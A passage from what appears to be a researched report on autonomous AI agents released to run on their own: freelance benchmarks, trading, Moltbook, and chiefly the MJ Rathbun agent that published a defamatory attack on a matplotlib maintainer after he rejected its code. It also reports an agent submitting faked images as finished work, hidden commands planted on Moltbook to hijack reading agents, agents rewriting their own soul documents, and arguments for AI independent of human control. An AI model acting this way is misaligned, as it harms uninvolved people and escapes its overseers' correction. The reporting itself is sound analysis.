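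Qu and colleagues cited a score of 2.5%, the best when the test launched in October 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects, but would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22. These results probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026.

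An agent that scores 16.1% might still not earn enough from freelance work to cover its running costs. The median project paid $200 and took a professional about 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI. If clients pay only for acceptable work and the agent has a 16.1% chance of success on each job, it can expect to earn about $32 from a $200 job, so it makes a profit only if each attempt costs less than that. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project and the other models up to $50, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

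The agent is more likely to cover its costs if it gets better-paid jobs. The 240 projects were worth about $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, though a few large ones raise that average. At the same success rate, a $600 job would bring in about $97 per attempt. Whether the agent profits depends on how much of the $150 it uses and how much the freelance site takes.

An agent with a low overall score might still make a profit if it took only the kinds of work it does well and submitted only its good results, but it would have to know which results are good. When the testers tried using AI judges instead of people, the judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, 新智元 reported. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the file. An agent that misjudged its own work in the same way would annoy a lot of clients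 with bad results.

The test also supplies the jobs, but a released agent would have to persuade strangers to hire it. On a market built for AI agents, sami won none of its bids.

### Shops and trading

Running a shop avoids the need to win over clients one at a time. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had language models manage 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, and compared them with a simple program that followed fixed stocking rules. Four of the five models made less money than the program. Shi and colleagues also measured returns per dollar of inference, as Qu and colleagues had wanted tests to do. This changed the ranking, so the model that makes the most money from a shop isn't necessarily the one best able to cover its own running costs.

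The simulation made the task easier in one respect, because the agent began with 20 machines in place and didn't have to build a business from nothing. The result is therefore more discouraging for agents that start with $100 and no customers.

Trading needs no customers, which may be why so many people try it. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), the largest record of how such agents perform, covers 3,505 agents that traded their users' real ether for memecoins over 21 days in February and March. A second group traded from June to August, mostly with pretend money at real prices. Neither group showed any skill at predicting which way prices would move, and the second lost money.

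The first group called its model 7.5 million times, or about 100 times a day for each agent. An agent with no trading advantage has to pay for those calls, and any trading fees, out of its capital. Some of the 3,505 agents presumably finished ahead by luck, and their owners could easily have wrongly concluded that the agents had learned to support themselves.

### Living on a windfall

The largest sums have come from token speculation. After three days, Lobstar Wilde had more in its wallet than Sami would have earned by selling 60,000 books.

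This kind of income is unreliable, but an agent with enough savings doesn't need a reliable income. At $15 a day, $300,000 would keep an agent like sami running for more than 50 years, even if it failed the break-even condition every week.

A released agent would first have to turn the windfall into something that keeps its value, such as stablecoins, while people still wanted to buy its tokens.

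## What happens to strangers who meet a released agent?

Unlike the people who chose to buy Truth Terminal's or Lobstar Wilde's memecoins and lost money, Scott Shambaugh did not choose to get involved with an agent. In February 2026 an AI agent offered code to a software project where he volunteers. When he turned it down, the agent published an article attacking him by name. The agent ran on OpenClaw, and its operator had earlier connected it to Moltbook, a website where such agents post to one another.

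### How OpenClaw works

The programmer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, which was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. OpenClaw answers through ordinary chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, so it looks like another contact to its owner.

OpenClaw keeps an agent going with a timer called the heartbeat. By default, it wakes the agent every 30 minutes, or every hour with some Anthropic accounts, to check whether anything needs attention. If nothing does, the model replies with a code word that the program doesn't pass on to the owner. The agent can also set up "cron jobs", tasks that run at fixed times, such as checking a website every morning.

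OpenClaw also adds the agent's soul document to the prompt in normal sessions. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends editing this file to adjust an agent's tone, humour and bluntness. The agent can edit it too. The default version, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, tells the agent that the file is "yours to evolve" and to inform the user of any changes. An agent's personality can therefore drift while the model stays the same, and an inattentive owner may not notice.

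### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-like discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. Agents given the site's instructions visited every few hours, read other agents' posts and decided whether to add anything. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They discussed their own consciousness, wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete and founded Crustafarianism, a religion about lobsters and moulting. To become one of its prophets, an agent had to run a script that rewrote its soul document.

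Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". *Moltbook*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is more careful. It suggests checking whether the agents' posts had real causes and effects, since nobody can settle whether the agents meant what they wrote. For example, if an agent complains that its owner makes it work on a tedious cryptocurrency site, one can check whether that site exists. At least one agent's posts seem to have had an effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* mentions an Indonesian owner who tweeted that his agent had met another Indonesian's agent and introduced the two owners.

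Many of the agents may have had a person prompting them, though. Shambaugh later cited an early Tsinghua University study, Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), as estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity, but the study measured something narrower.

Li reasoned that an agent left alone posts at the regular intervals set by its heartbeat, while a person who steps in makes the timing less regular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts, which measures how much they vary, by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one whose gaps vary by about as much as their average length scores 1.

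| Score | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share of classified accounts | Share of all posting accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| None | Fewer than five posts | 46,094 | | 82.4% |

The 54% is a share of accounts, not of activity, and it leaves out more than four fifths of the accounts that posted. It also includes people who occasionally prompted a real agent, which is different from pretending to be an agent.

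Irregular timing isn't good evidence of a human either, because an agent decides at each visit whether to post. If it posts with probability p each time, its score will tend towards √(1 − p), so an agent that posts at random on half its visits will score about 0.7 without human involvement. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits. Outages have a bigger effect. An agent that makes 20 posts exactly four hours apart, except for one two-day gap when its owner's computer is off, scores about 1.6. The method can also count a person's opinions as an agent's own, because the person can write them into the agent's soul document and let it post them on schedule.

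Li's main check on the method relied on an outage. Moltbook went offline for a couple of days after researchers found a security hole, and owners had to reconnect their agents when it returned. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it came back, 87.7% had irregular timing, and Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But Li also attributes a surge of regular accounts over the same few days to unattended agents resuming before people did, which conflicts with that conclusion. If every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, the order in which they came back mostly shows how attentive the owners were.

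Li also traced six famous themes, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, to the first account that posted about each. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous. But Li could classify only four of the six by timing, and four picked at random from the table would include no autonomous accounts about half the time.

Other evidence of human involvement is stronger than the evidence from timing. Li reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have, or 88 agents per person. The news site 404 Media found that the same security hole let anyone post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist. People clearly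 staged some of what made Moltbook famous, but no estimate of the human share of the site deserves much confidence.

### A code change for matplotlib

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and people download it about 130 million times a month. Volunteers, including Shambaugh, review the changes that strangers offer through GitHub. AI coding tools had caused a surge of poor contributions, so the project required any new code to have a person behind it who could show that they understood the change. It also set aside some easy tasks for newcomers.

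The agent called itself MJ Rathbun, apparently after Mary Jane Rathbun, a Smithsonian zoologist who specialized in crustaceans. Its GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, was created on January 31, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)*. On February 10 it took on a task labelled "Good first issue", as the programmer Willison (2026) noted. The task was to substitute a faster equivalent for a function that joins columns of numbers.

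The agent first replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files, and matplotlib's automated tests failed almost immediately because the two functions treat some data differently. It then cut the change to nine replacements in four files, which passed. Its sensible and good-humoured blog post about this, Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), concludes that mechanical replacements are dangerous and that the agent should have tested its code before sending it in.

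Shambaugh closed the request because the task was "intended for human contributors", not because of the quality of the code. Another scientific library, silx, has a similar rule. Its *Policy on generative AI* explains that easy tasks are valuable because people learn by doing them, and that this benefit is lost when an AI does them.

### The attack and the apology

MJ Rathbun searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub and found at least seven of his performance improvements that matplotlib had accepted. It then wrote an article of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In it, the agent contrasted a 25% speed-up of Shambaugh's with its own 36% and accused him of hypocrisy. (The 36% was for a single operation, cut from about 21 to 13 millionths of a second.) The agent attributed his decision to insecurity and imagined him wondering, "If an AI can do this,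 what's my value?"

Shambaugh wrote on his blog, The Shamblog, that the article also presented made-up details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet. The agent published the article on its own blog and linked to it under the closed request, where the other maintainers would see it.

Rathbun's follow-up post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), covers the attack in the format of a project report. It shares two headings with the good-humoured post of the day before, "What I Learned" and "Next Steps". The lessons included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". One of the next steps was to document future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

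The agent then reversed its position in a third post, also dated February 11 and preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026). The post begins, "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer". It describes the earlier response as personal and unfair, and includes a promise to read projects' policies before contributing. By then Shambaugh had replied on GitHub to explain the policy and object to the attack, so the model was probably responding to a prompt that contained his objections.

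Shambaugh and a reader, Robert Lehmann, reconstructed the agent's activity from GitHub's records. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the article eight hours after it started. When Shambaugh described this, nobody had yet claimed the agent, and it was still offering code to other projects.

The attack affected Shambaugh but didn't ruin him. About a quarter of commenters on the dispute took the agent's side, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story, but had to retract its article because the reporter's AI tool had made up quotations from Shambaugh. Shambaugh worried that an employer's chatbot might one day find the attack and repeat it.

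He considers himself unusually well prepared because he recognized his attacker as an AI agent, had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and had time to write a reply the same day. Someone without those advantages might have thought an obsessive stranger had written the article.

### "you respond, dont ask me"

The operator came forward about six days after the article appeared, but remained anonymous. In a statement quoted by The Shamblog, the operator describes the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent was supposed to create and manage its own scheduled tasks for almost everything, including checking for replies and finding new projects. It also had to blog frequently so that the operator could read the posts "rather then getting messages".

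The operator's messages were mostly a few words long, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent relayed the angry reaction to the article, the operator told it "you should act more professional". The statement describes the arrangement as "five to ten word replies with min supervision".

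This suggests that the agent was bringing at least some of its dealings with people to its operator, who told it to stop asking. The operator was more careful about other things, but those precautions protected only the operator, not the people the agent dealt with. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. It also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing.

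In a statement, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Between these denials, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", almost certainly leaving out a "not". The apology was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain why the agent had kept running for six more days. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it.

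Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent stopped. The operator also deleted the machines it had run on, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable" (Slashdot, 2026). That presumably destroyed the best evidence of what happened, such as the operator's full messages and any earlier versions of the soul document.

### Which lines of the soul document may have mattered

The operator published the soul document, which opens by telling the agent that it is important and adds, "Your a scientific programming God!" It tells the agent to have strong opinions, be resourceful, call things out and support free speech. Under "Don't stand down", it says, "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." The only real rule is not to be an asshole or leak private information, and "Everything else is fair game."

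OpenClaw's personality guide includes much of this in a prompt that owners can paste in if they find their agent bland. The prompt tells the agent to rewrite its own soul document. It has the same instructions about strong opinions, brevity and calling things out, and its passage on swearing matches MJ Rathbun's almost word for word. The guide may have reached its present form after February, but the wording is too close to be a coincidence. The operator probably used an early version of the prompt or copied from someone who had.

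The instruction to call things out makes sense in a private chat. In the stock prompt, the agent is meant to warn its owner before they do something dumb. But MJ Rathbun dealt with strangers in public, where the same bluntness can humiliate someone. The guide advises owners to consider the setting if an agent posts publicly, and says the agent should be sharp but not annoying.

The lines about being a god, not standing down and free speech aren't in the stock prompt or the default document. They are the most likely to have mattered, because together they tell the agent that its work is excellent, that a person who opposes it may be a bully, and that it should speak up. The refusal fitted this description well. Theahura, a blogger Shambaugh quotes, also picked out the lines about being a god and about free speech.

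MJ Rathbun's version of the document also has no instruction to be careful with public actions. OpenClaw's current template includes the instruction "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for", and another official copy, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md*, has one about being careful with emails, tweets and anything public. If the default had such an instruction in February, either the operator or the agent removed it. The operator was telling the agent not to ask first.

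Even so, nobody can say which line of the document caused the attack. The document also included an instruction to prefer "charm over cruelty", and the rule against being an asshole should have discouraged the attack. Finding the cause would require giving the same model the same refusal many times, with and without each line. The model running at the time isn't publicly known, but testing several likely ones would still be informative.

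### Why no jailbreak was needed

MJ Rathbun's soul document is in plain English, and Shambaugh thinks the most remarkable thing about it is how ordinary it is. He found none of the elaborate role play or strange strings of text that jailbreaks often rely on.

One reason is that a jailbreak overcomes a refusal, and there was little here for a model to refuse. Looking up a programmer's public contributions, comparing two speed-ups, writing an opinionated blog post and putting a link in a comment are all ordinary tasks. A model that refused any of them would be useless for a lot of legitimate work. The harm came from combining them against a volunteer who had followed his project's rules, and the model had to judge the situation as a whole to recognize it.

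The attack also resembled calling out hypocrisy and discrimination, which people often approve of, and the agent's article used the language of prejudice and fairness throughout. But the article was wrong about the facts. Reserving a beginner's task for a human beginner isn't bigotry, and matplotlib's published policy would have explained why. Programmers also often post angrily online when their code is rejected, so the model had probably seen many such posts in its training.

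ChaosGPT mainly produced tweets after its operator told it to destroy humanity. The 2026 agent MJ Rathbun was far more capable, so a bad decision it made while following its operator's instruction to fix bugs in scientific software harmed a person.

For this kind of failure, a restriction in the software would be more reliable than one in the soul document. A reader of Shambaugh's blog, who was promoting his own agent program, rightly wrote that a text prompt gives an owner a suggestion box instead of a firewall. If the agent's program had held every new blog post until the operator approved it, the article would have stayed a draft whatever the soul document said. But it would still have been published if the operator had approved drafts as carelessly as they answered messages.

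### Who wrote the article?

Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives odds for each.

He thinks it 75% likely that the agent wrote and published the article without anyone ordering or approving it. The agent already had a blog and a history of activity, and it could do all of this with its usual GitHub tools. The research and long posts appeared too quickly for a person working by hand, and they contained invented facts and the usual mannerisms of AI writing. The operator's statement has spelling mistakes and wanders. It also uses curly apostrophes, as a word processor does, while the agent's posts use straight ones.

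Shambaugh estimates a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it. The operator is anonymous, has an obvious reason to play down their role, and could have made up the soul document. They could also message the agent throughout the 59 hours. They might have wanted attention or enjoyed trolling. Money could also have been a motive, since someone created a RATHBUN memecoin within an hour or two of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News, but Shambaugh thinks opportunists were behind it. Strangers had also issued the GOAT and Lobstar Wilde coins.

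The remaining 5% is the probability that a person posed as an AI and either wrote the article or had a chatbot write it. As evidence for this, Shambaugh notes that no such attack had happened before and cites the 54% figure for Moltbook. The figure is weak evidence because it describes irregular posting on a different site. The 59 hours of activity are strong evidence against this explanation, because one person couldn't have kept it up by hand.

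They are much weaker evidence against an order from the operator, because the article took only an hour or two of that time. In a later interview, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh acknowledged that someone could have been steering for part of the run. The writing style doesn't rule out an order either, because an agent acting on orders would have written in the same style, at the same speed and with the same mistakes.

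The evidence that the agent acted without orders is weaker. It apologized and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a troll's behavior. The article stayed online after the apology, which may mean that nobody was monitoring the blog, although it was gone by the time *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun* appeared on a software company's forum. There was also little reason to expect the article to attract attention. The agent commented that it received guidance about dealing with maintainers only after the incident, but The Shamblog gives this little weight because the agent also claimed to have deployed itself.

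One reader suspected that the operator had been role-playing as MJ Rathbun, took the refusal personally, and prompted a retaliation under the character's name, because she found the article too different from the rest of the blog. The tone did change, but it changed right after the refusal, and the follow-up post still ended with lessons and next steps, much as the earlier post had.

Shambaugh's estimates imply odds of almost four to one that the agent, if there was one, wasn't acting on orders. Those odds may be slightly too high, since the operator deleted the machines that could have settled the question. But it is still more likely that the agent acted unprompted, because an operator who had ordered the attack could have stayed silent and probably escaped notice.

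In that version, Shambaugh is unsure how the soul document became so combative. The operator may have written it that way, or the agent may have edited it little by little, perhaps under the influence of Moltbook. The operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" appeared. Shambaugh takes the misspelled lines as a sign of a human author and the lines in an AI style as a sign of self-editing. The second inference is weaker, because the operator could have pasted AI-sounding lines from the stock prompt in OpenClaw's guide. Shambaugh expects that the operator wrote some of the lines and the agent wrote others.

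He argues that it hardly matters to other people whether the operator ordered the attack. If so, agents make targeted harassment easy to carry out and hard to trace. If not, software that met an obstacle went after the person responsible for it.

### How common is this?

No one knows how often such attacks happen. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the MJ Rathbun case as Incident 1373, with "Allegedly" in the title. The case is still the clearest documented example of a privately run agent attacking a stranger. Reported cases can't show how common the attacks are, because a victim has to realize that an agent was responsible and get someone to take notice. OpenClaw was on hundreds of thousands of computers in February. If only one installation in 10,000 had produced a similar attack, there would have been at least 20, and most of the victims wouldn't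 have had a widely read blog in which to describe what happened.

Wasted time is probably a much more common harm. An agent can write a code change in minutes and send others to dozens of projects, and a volunteer has to read each one. Shambaugh wrote that agents acting entirely alone had started appearing at matplotlib only in the weeks before the incident.

Other projects also have rules against them. NumPy's *AI Policy* forbids agents to submit code autonomously and requires a human to check it first. NumPy is the library whose function MJ Rathbun was trying to replace. On February 23, the developers of the operating system NuttX began voting on whether to adopt matplotlib's policy. One participant, Jehudi (2026), wanted softer wording that would let the project ban people whose bots sent poor contributions but still allow good ones. Maintainers evidently consider the problem real, but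 these rules don't show how many agents have caused it.

Four automated accounts also wrote almost a third of the comments that Li collected from Moltbook's first days, posting nearly all of them on February 5. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a script. Li also cites a finding by the Simula Research Laboratory that 2.6% of the site's content contained hidden commands meant to hijack any agent that read it. These commands put other agents' owners at risk, because an agent that obeyed might expose its owner's files and accounts.

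Some agents have safeguards against this sort of outburst. In *Tom's Notes*, tom-assistant describes a rule that it must wait 24 to 48 hours before publishing each blog post, especially after something has gone wrong. The rule might have helped MJ Rathbun, whose apology is dated the same day as the attack, but mainly if the operator had read the draft. The agent apologized only after people objected, and they couldn't have objected to a draft they hadn't seen.

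## Why do people release agents?

MJ Rathbun's operator gave their reasons only after the agent had attacked someone, and most other builders' reasons are scattered through interviews and launch posts. The best systematic evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who studied why people run AI agents on blockchains and sealed hardware instead of ordinary servers. They interviewed 13 people with experience of such agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each, about what had drawn them to the idea and what might go wrong. They also analysed ten recorded talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 summit on AI agents and Ethereum.

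Hu and colleagues identify "trust" as the main motive. The builders wanted systems in which nobody has to trust a person or a company. Some thought that machines are less likely to cheat than people. One developer asked how anyone who deposits money into an agent can know that "it won't be back-doored or hijacked", and saw sealed processors as the only answer. Others mainly objected to a single company or administrator having so much power.

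Participants also cared about privacy, resistance to censorship and community ownership. Some reasons were more mundane. The creator of a social app liked that an agent can keep applying a group's rules when its members are asleep or have left. "No one has to wake up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction," he said.

The sample has weaknesses. Hu and colleagues emailed developers they knew of and then asked them for referrals, which they acknowledge tends to produce participants with similar backgrounds. Many participants also had a commercial stake in the answer. Judging by their job descriptions, ten of the 13 worked on products or investments in the field, and the other three worked in research. Five of the ten were at companies that supply the decentralized computing that such agents run on. Those companies gain customers if traders and app makers come to believe that an agent is trustworthy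 only on this kind of hardware.

The study explains why someone who has already decided to build an agent would lock themselves out of it, but not why people release agents in general. Its explanation fits TEE_HEE and Spore.fun, but ChaosGPT and MJ Rathbun ran on ordinary computers, and nothing suggests that their operators cared about proving anything to anyone. The evidence for the motives of people like them is mostly what each one has said and done.

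### Curiosity and the "social experiment"

Nik Pash said he gave Lobstar Wilde $50,000 because he was bored. Marvin Tong made curiosity part of his pitch for Spore.fun. In an edited English version of his launch essay, he compares watching the agents to watching an ant farm and writes that "the fun lies in discovery and curiosity". He wanted to see what strategies the agents would develop and whether they would compete or cooperate.

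MJ Rathbun's operator gave the best-known explanation of this kind in a statement published by The Shamblog: "I kind of framed this internally as a kind of social experiment." The operator added that it had certainly turned into one.

The operator did want to know whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software, and their short messages asking what it had fixed fit that aim. But this is a test of software, and someone running a social experiment would want to know how people were reacting. When the agent brought its operator other people's comments, the operator told it not to ask. Nobody can check how the operator framed the project "internally", and they described it as a social experiment only after the attack had become notorious.

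Researchers who study human behaviour usually need permission. Hu and colleagues got approval from a university ethics board and consent from each person they interviewed about agents. The volunteers at matplotlib never agreed to take part in an experiment. The operator also deleted the machines that held most of the evidence, which researchers would normally keep.

Readers of The Shamblog disagreed about the explanation. One mocked "the classic 'social experiment' defense", while another sympathized with Shambaugh but still found the episode interesting as an experiment. Both may be right, because other people can learn from an accident even if the person who caused it wasn't doing research.

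Curiosity was probably part of the motive. The operator had no known product to sell, and they left the agent running for days after the backlash, though stopping it would have been safer. The term "social experiment" describes their attitude fairly well, but not how they ran the agent.

### Art and attention

Hu and colleagues write that Truth Terminal began as performance art, but Andy Ayrey, an artist, mostly talks about what happens to ideas once a language model has absorbed them. He told Agnew that when a model takes in a large body of text, the stories in it come to life and spread through people. "The memes we put out into the world today become tomorrow's souls," he said, meaning that what people post now will end up in the training data of later models. He wants people to fill that data with varied, hopeful writing and pictures to make future models better.

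Ayrey suggested that this would take several trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Truth Terminal was trained on about 500 megabytes of text, or 125 million tokens at roughly four characters per token. Even two trillion tokens would be 16,000 times as much. One bot's posts couldn't make much difference at that scale, so the plan would need a great many people, with models doing most of the writing.

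Ayrey also seems to have found this purpose after the project began. He introduced it as "the lesson that I'm drawing from this", and Pirate Wires (2025) describes the bot as the accidental result of "a jailbreaking experiment gone wrong". A person's reason for keeping an agent running can be quite different from their reason for starting it, and interviews given afterwards tend to mix the two.

Hardly anyone says they released an agent to get attention, but many people who released one got a lot of it. Jackson Greathouse Fall's Twitter following grew about 24-fold within weeks after he gave GPT-4 $100. Sigil Wen's essay announcing the Automaton had 5 million views by the time of his interview with TBPN Digest. Shambaugh lists attention among the possible motives of MJ Rathbun's operator, along with curiosity, ideology and trolling.

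Fame wasn't always pleasant for Ayrey, who told Agnew that the experience had been "a bit close to the edge of sanity at a few points" and that he relied on level-headed friends to keep him grounded. Attention is also a less convincing explanation for people who hide their names. The operators of ChaosGPT and MJ Rathbun couldn't use their agents' notoriety to get a job or a customer without revealing themselves. They may have enjoyed watching the commotion, but that is a smaller reward.

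### Money

Tong contrasted Spore.fun with systems that "encourage human greed" and asked people to entrust it with their imagination instead of their savings. However, every agent had to rent a sealed server from Phala, the company he founded. Phala now features Spore.fun on its website as an example of what its cloud can do.

Tong may still have been sincere, since a person who starts a company selling sealed hardware probably believes that sealed hardware is important. But the experiment was also an advertisement, which helps explain why its digital organisms needed to be paying tenants.

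Ayrey's case is different because he started the Infinite Backrooms months before Andreessen's gift and about seven months before GOAT existed, so he can't have been counting on the coin. He complained to Agnew that other people were making a lot of money "off the output of what is basically — a baby".

Pirate Wires was "pretty sure" that Truth Terminal's creator became a millionaire. This was a guess, but his own figures make it plausible. He said in October 2024 that he held 1.25 million GOAT tokens. At the November peak each was worth around $1.30, so his holding would have been worth about $1.6 million if he still had all of it and could have found buyers. The money might explain why he kept Truth Terminal going, but not why he built it. Builders who later used platforms such as Virtuals can't make the same defence, because an agent there can come with its own token from the start.

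Wen's finances are harder to interpret. He told TBPN Digest that he had maxed out his credit cards buying servers for other people's agents. The project had no announced funding, and he hadn't settled on a business structure. He may not have been seeking profit, or he may have been spending in the hope of making money later, as many founders do. Wen compared automatons to start-ups, saying that most would fail and a few would do extremely well. The seller of their servers could profit even if nearly all of them failed, as long as new ones with money to spend kept appearing.

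*Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) describes a more modest financial motive. An OpenClaw agent makes paid model calls each time its timer wakes it, so someone who leaves it on overnight may get a large bill. The Automaton appealed to such people because it promised that the agent would pay the bill itself. This motive requires no philosophical commitment and may be more common than the more ambitious ones, but nobody has surveyed ordinary users to find out.

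### Creating life, and warning people about it

Tong wrote that Spore.fun was about "nurturing a digital species". He thought people couldn't design artificial general intelligence and had to cultivate it instead. He argued that human-designed AI, like a child raised by wolves, would never reach its full potential, though he acknowledged the founders of Rome as a counterexample.

A bigger problem with the analogy than Rome is that Spore.fun's agents all used the same language model, which people had designed and trained on human writing. Reproduction changed only the settings around the model, so even a thousand generations would have improved those settings without producing a mind free of its makers' limitations.

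Wen also borrowed from artificial life. He told TBPN Digest that his inspiration was Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules and produce complicated patterns. He also talked about "agentic sociology", a play on the "cosmic sociology" of the science fiction series *The Three-Body Problem*, in which civilizations compete for finite resources. In Wen's version, agents compete for finite computing power.

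Someone who releases agents to study artificial life would normally decide in advance what to measure. Spore.fun measured success only by the price of a memecoin. The scientific questions came from Hu and Rong, who studied the project but did not run it. This motive is more plausible for the Japanese team behind OpenLife, which gave its agents fixed budgets, recorded their spending and admitted where its own changes had made the results harder to interpret.

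Warning people is the motive with the weakest evidence. Ayrey came closest to expressing it when he told Agnew that "people don't know just how much capability overhang there is". A capability overhang is what a system could already do if someone brought it out. He thought people were used to chatbots playing a helpful assistant and didn't realize how many other roles the same models could play. His own bot had unsettled him so badly that he expected not to sleep for a week.

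That is a warning, but he seems to have reached that conclusion while working on the bot. He also called himself "ultimately optimistic". Other people have used released agents as warnings more than the operators have. The Center for AI Safety did this with ChaosGPT, and Shambaugh with the agent that attacked him.

### Wen's case for independent AI

An agent that does something interesting or profitable would satisfy most of these motives. Wen was more ambitious and wanted AI to be independent of people.

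Wen argues that models are held back by a lack of permission, not of intelligence. "The most intelligent system ever built cannot buy a $5 server," Conway Research writes on the Automaton's front page. A model can write the code for a website, but a person has to open the hosting account, enter the card details and approve the payment. He told TBPN Digest that login screens and access keys are left over from an internet made for humans. If agents can pay with stablecoins, they can get past all of these barriers.

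He then argues that computing costs money, so an agent without a sponsor has to earn some. ChainCatcher summarizes his next step by comparing the agent to a child that must learn to support itself. Without that ability, an agent isn't autonomous, even if it has an identity, a wallet and somewhere to look for work. Conway Research says an agent that stops creating value runs out of money and dies, which it describes as physics rather than punishment.

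Wen expects independent agents to arrive whether or not he builds them. He thinks that as models get cheaper to run, agents will far outnumber people on the internet. He therefore argues that building them in public, where others can watch what happens, is safer than letting them develop in private.

The first step is right that approving each purchase is inconvenient. That is a reason to let agents make payments, but not to make them independent of their owners. An owner can give an agent a prepaid card with a $50 limit. The agent can then buy a $5 server without anybody's help, but the owner can still refuse to top up the card.

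The second step has a more serious gap, because an agent can earn the money it needs to survive without creating value, for example by defrauding people or hyping a token. Wen evidently knows this, because the Automaton's constitution forbids spam, scams and theft. Those rules would be unnecessary if physics guaranteed that only useful agents survived.

### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin replied publicly on February 19, 2026, in a post that began "Bro, this is wrong," as quoted in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. He mainly objected that the project lengthens the "feedback distance between humans and AIs".

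Feedback distance is roughly how long it takes, and how many steps, for a person to notice what an AI has done and correct it. It is short when a programmer asks for code and runs it straight away, and long when an agent picks its own business and its owner checks on it two weeks later. Buterin thought that for now the result was "slop", which didn't solve useful problems and wasn't even much fun. CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* quotes his warning that once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, this approach maximizes the chance of an "irreversible anti-human outcome", and that even Wen would come to regret it.

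Buterin also denied that the Automaton was sovereign, because it ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused Wen of encouraging people to think that dependence on big companies can be "put in a corner and ignored", which is the attitude Ethereum exists to oppose. EtherWorld quotes him as saying that "the point of ethereum is to set us free", where "us" means people.

He doesn't oppose AI agents in principle. In one of the talks Hu and colleagues analysed, he described AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel, and suggested that agents could moderate content or help distribute public funds. In January 2025 he had contrasted independent, self-replicating AI with what he called "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant robots that a person sits inside and steers.

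The remark about slop has held up well so far. The Automaton-like agent that earned nothing in two weeks spent much of its time on unrequested proposals. A defender of Wen could answer that the market also provides feedback. Customers don't buy work they dislike, and an agent with no customers eventually stops, so the market should correct an agent's mistakes even if its creator never looks.

This point is reasonable for customers, but it doesn't cover the other people an agent affects. Shambaugh had never bought anything from MJ Rathbun, so he had no payment to withhold when it attacked him. An agent could have satisfied customers and plenty of money while it spammed thousands of other people. Market feedback is also slow for an agent with savings, because a windfall can keep it running for years after its last sale.

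An agent that depends on Anthropic or OpenAI isn't sovereign, as Buterin objects, but it is easier to stop because the company can close the account. Conway Research also lists Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, among those its agents can use. Running automatons on such models, and on hardware outside Conway's control, would answer Buterin's complaint about big companies but worsen the feedback problem, his other objection. He could consistently say that automatons lack the independence Wen's project claims for them, and that giving it to them would be no improvement because they shouldn't have it.

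### Replies to Buterin

TBPN Digest interviewed Wen on the same day as Buterin's post. Wen's argument for building in public is relevant to the objection, though it wasn't a direct reply. Open code shortens one kind of feedback distance, because programmers can find a dangerous feature and propose a fix. Conway Research also promises that creators can audit every change their agents make to themselves.

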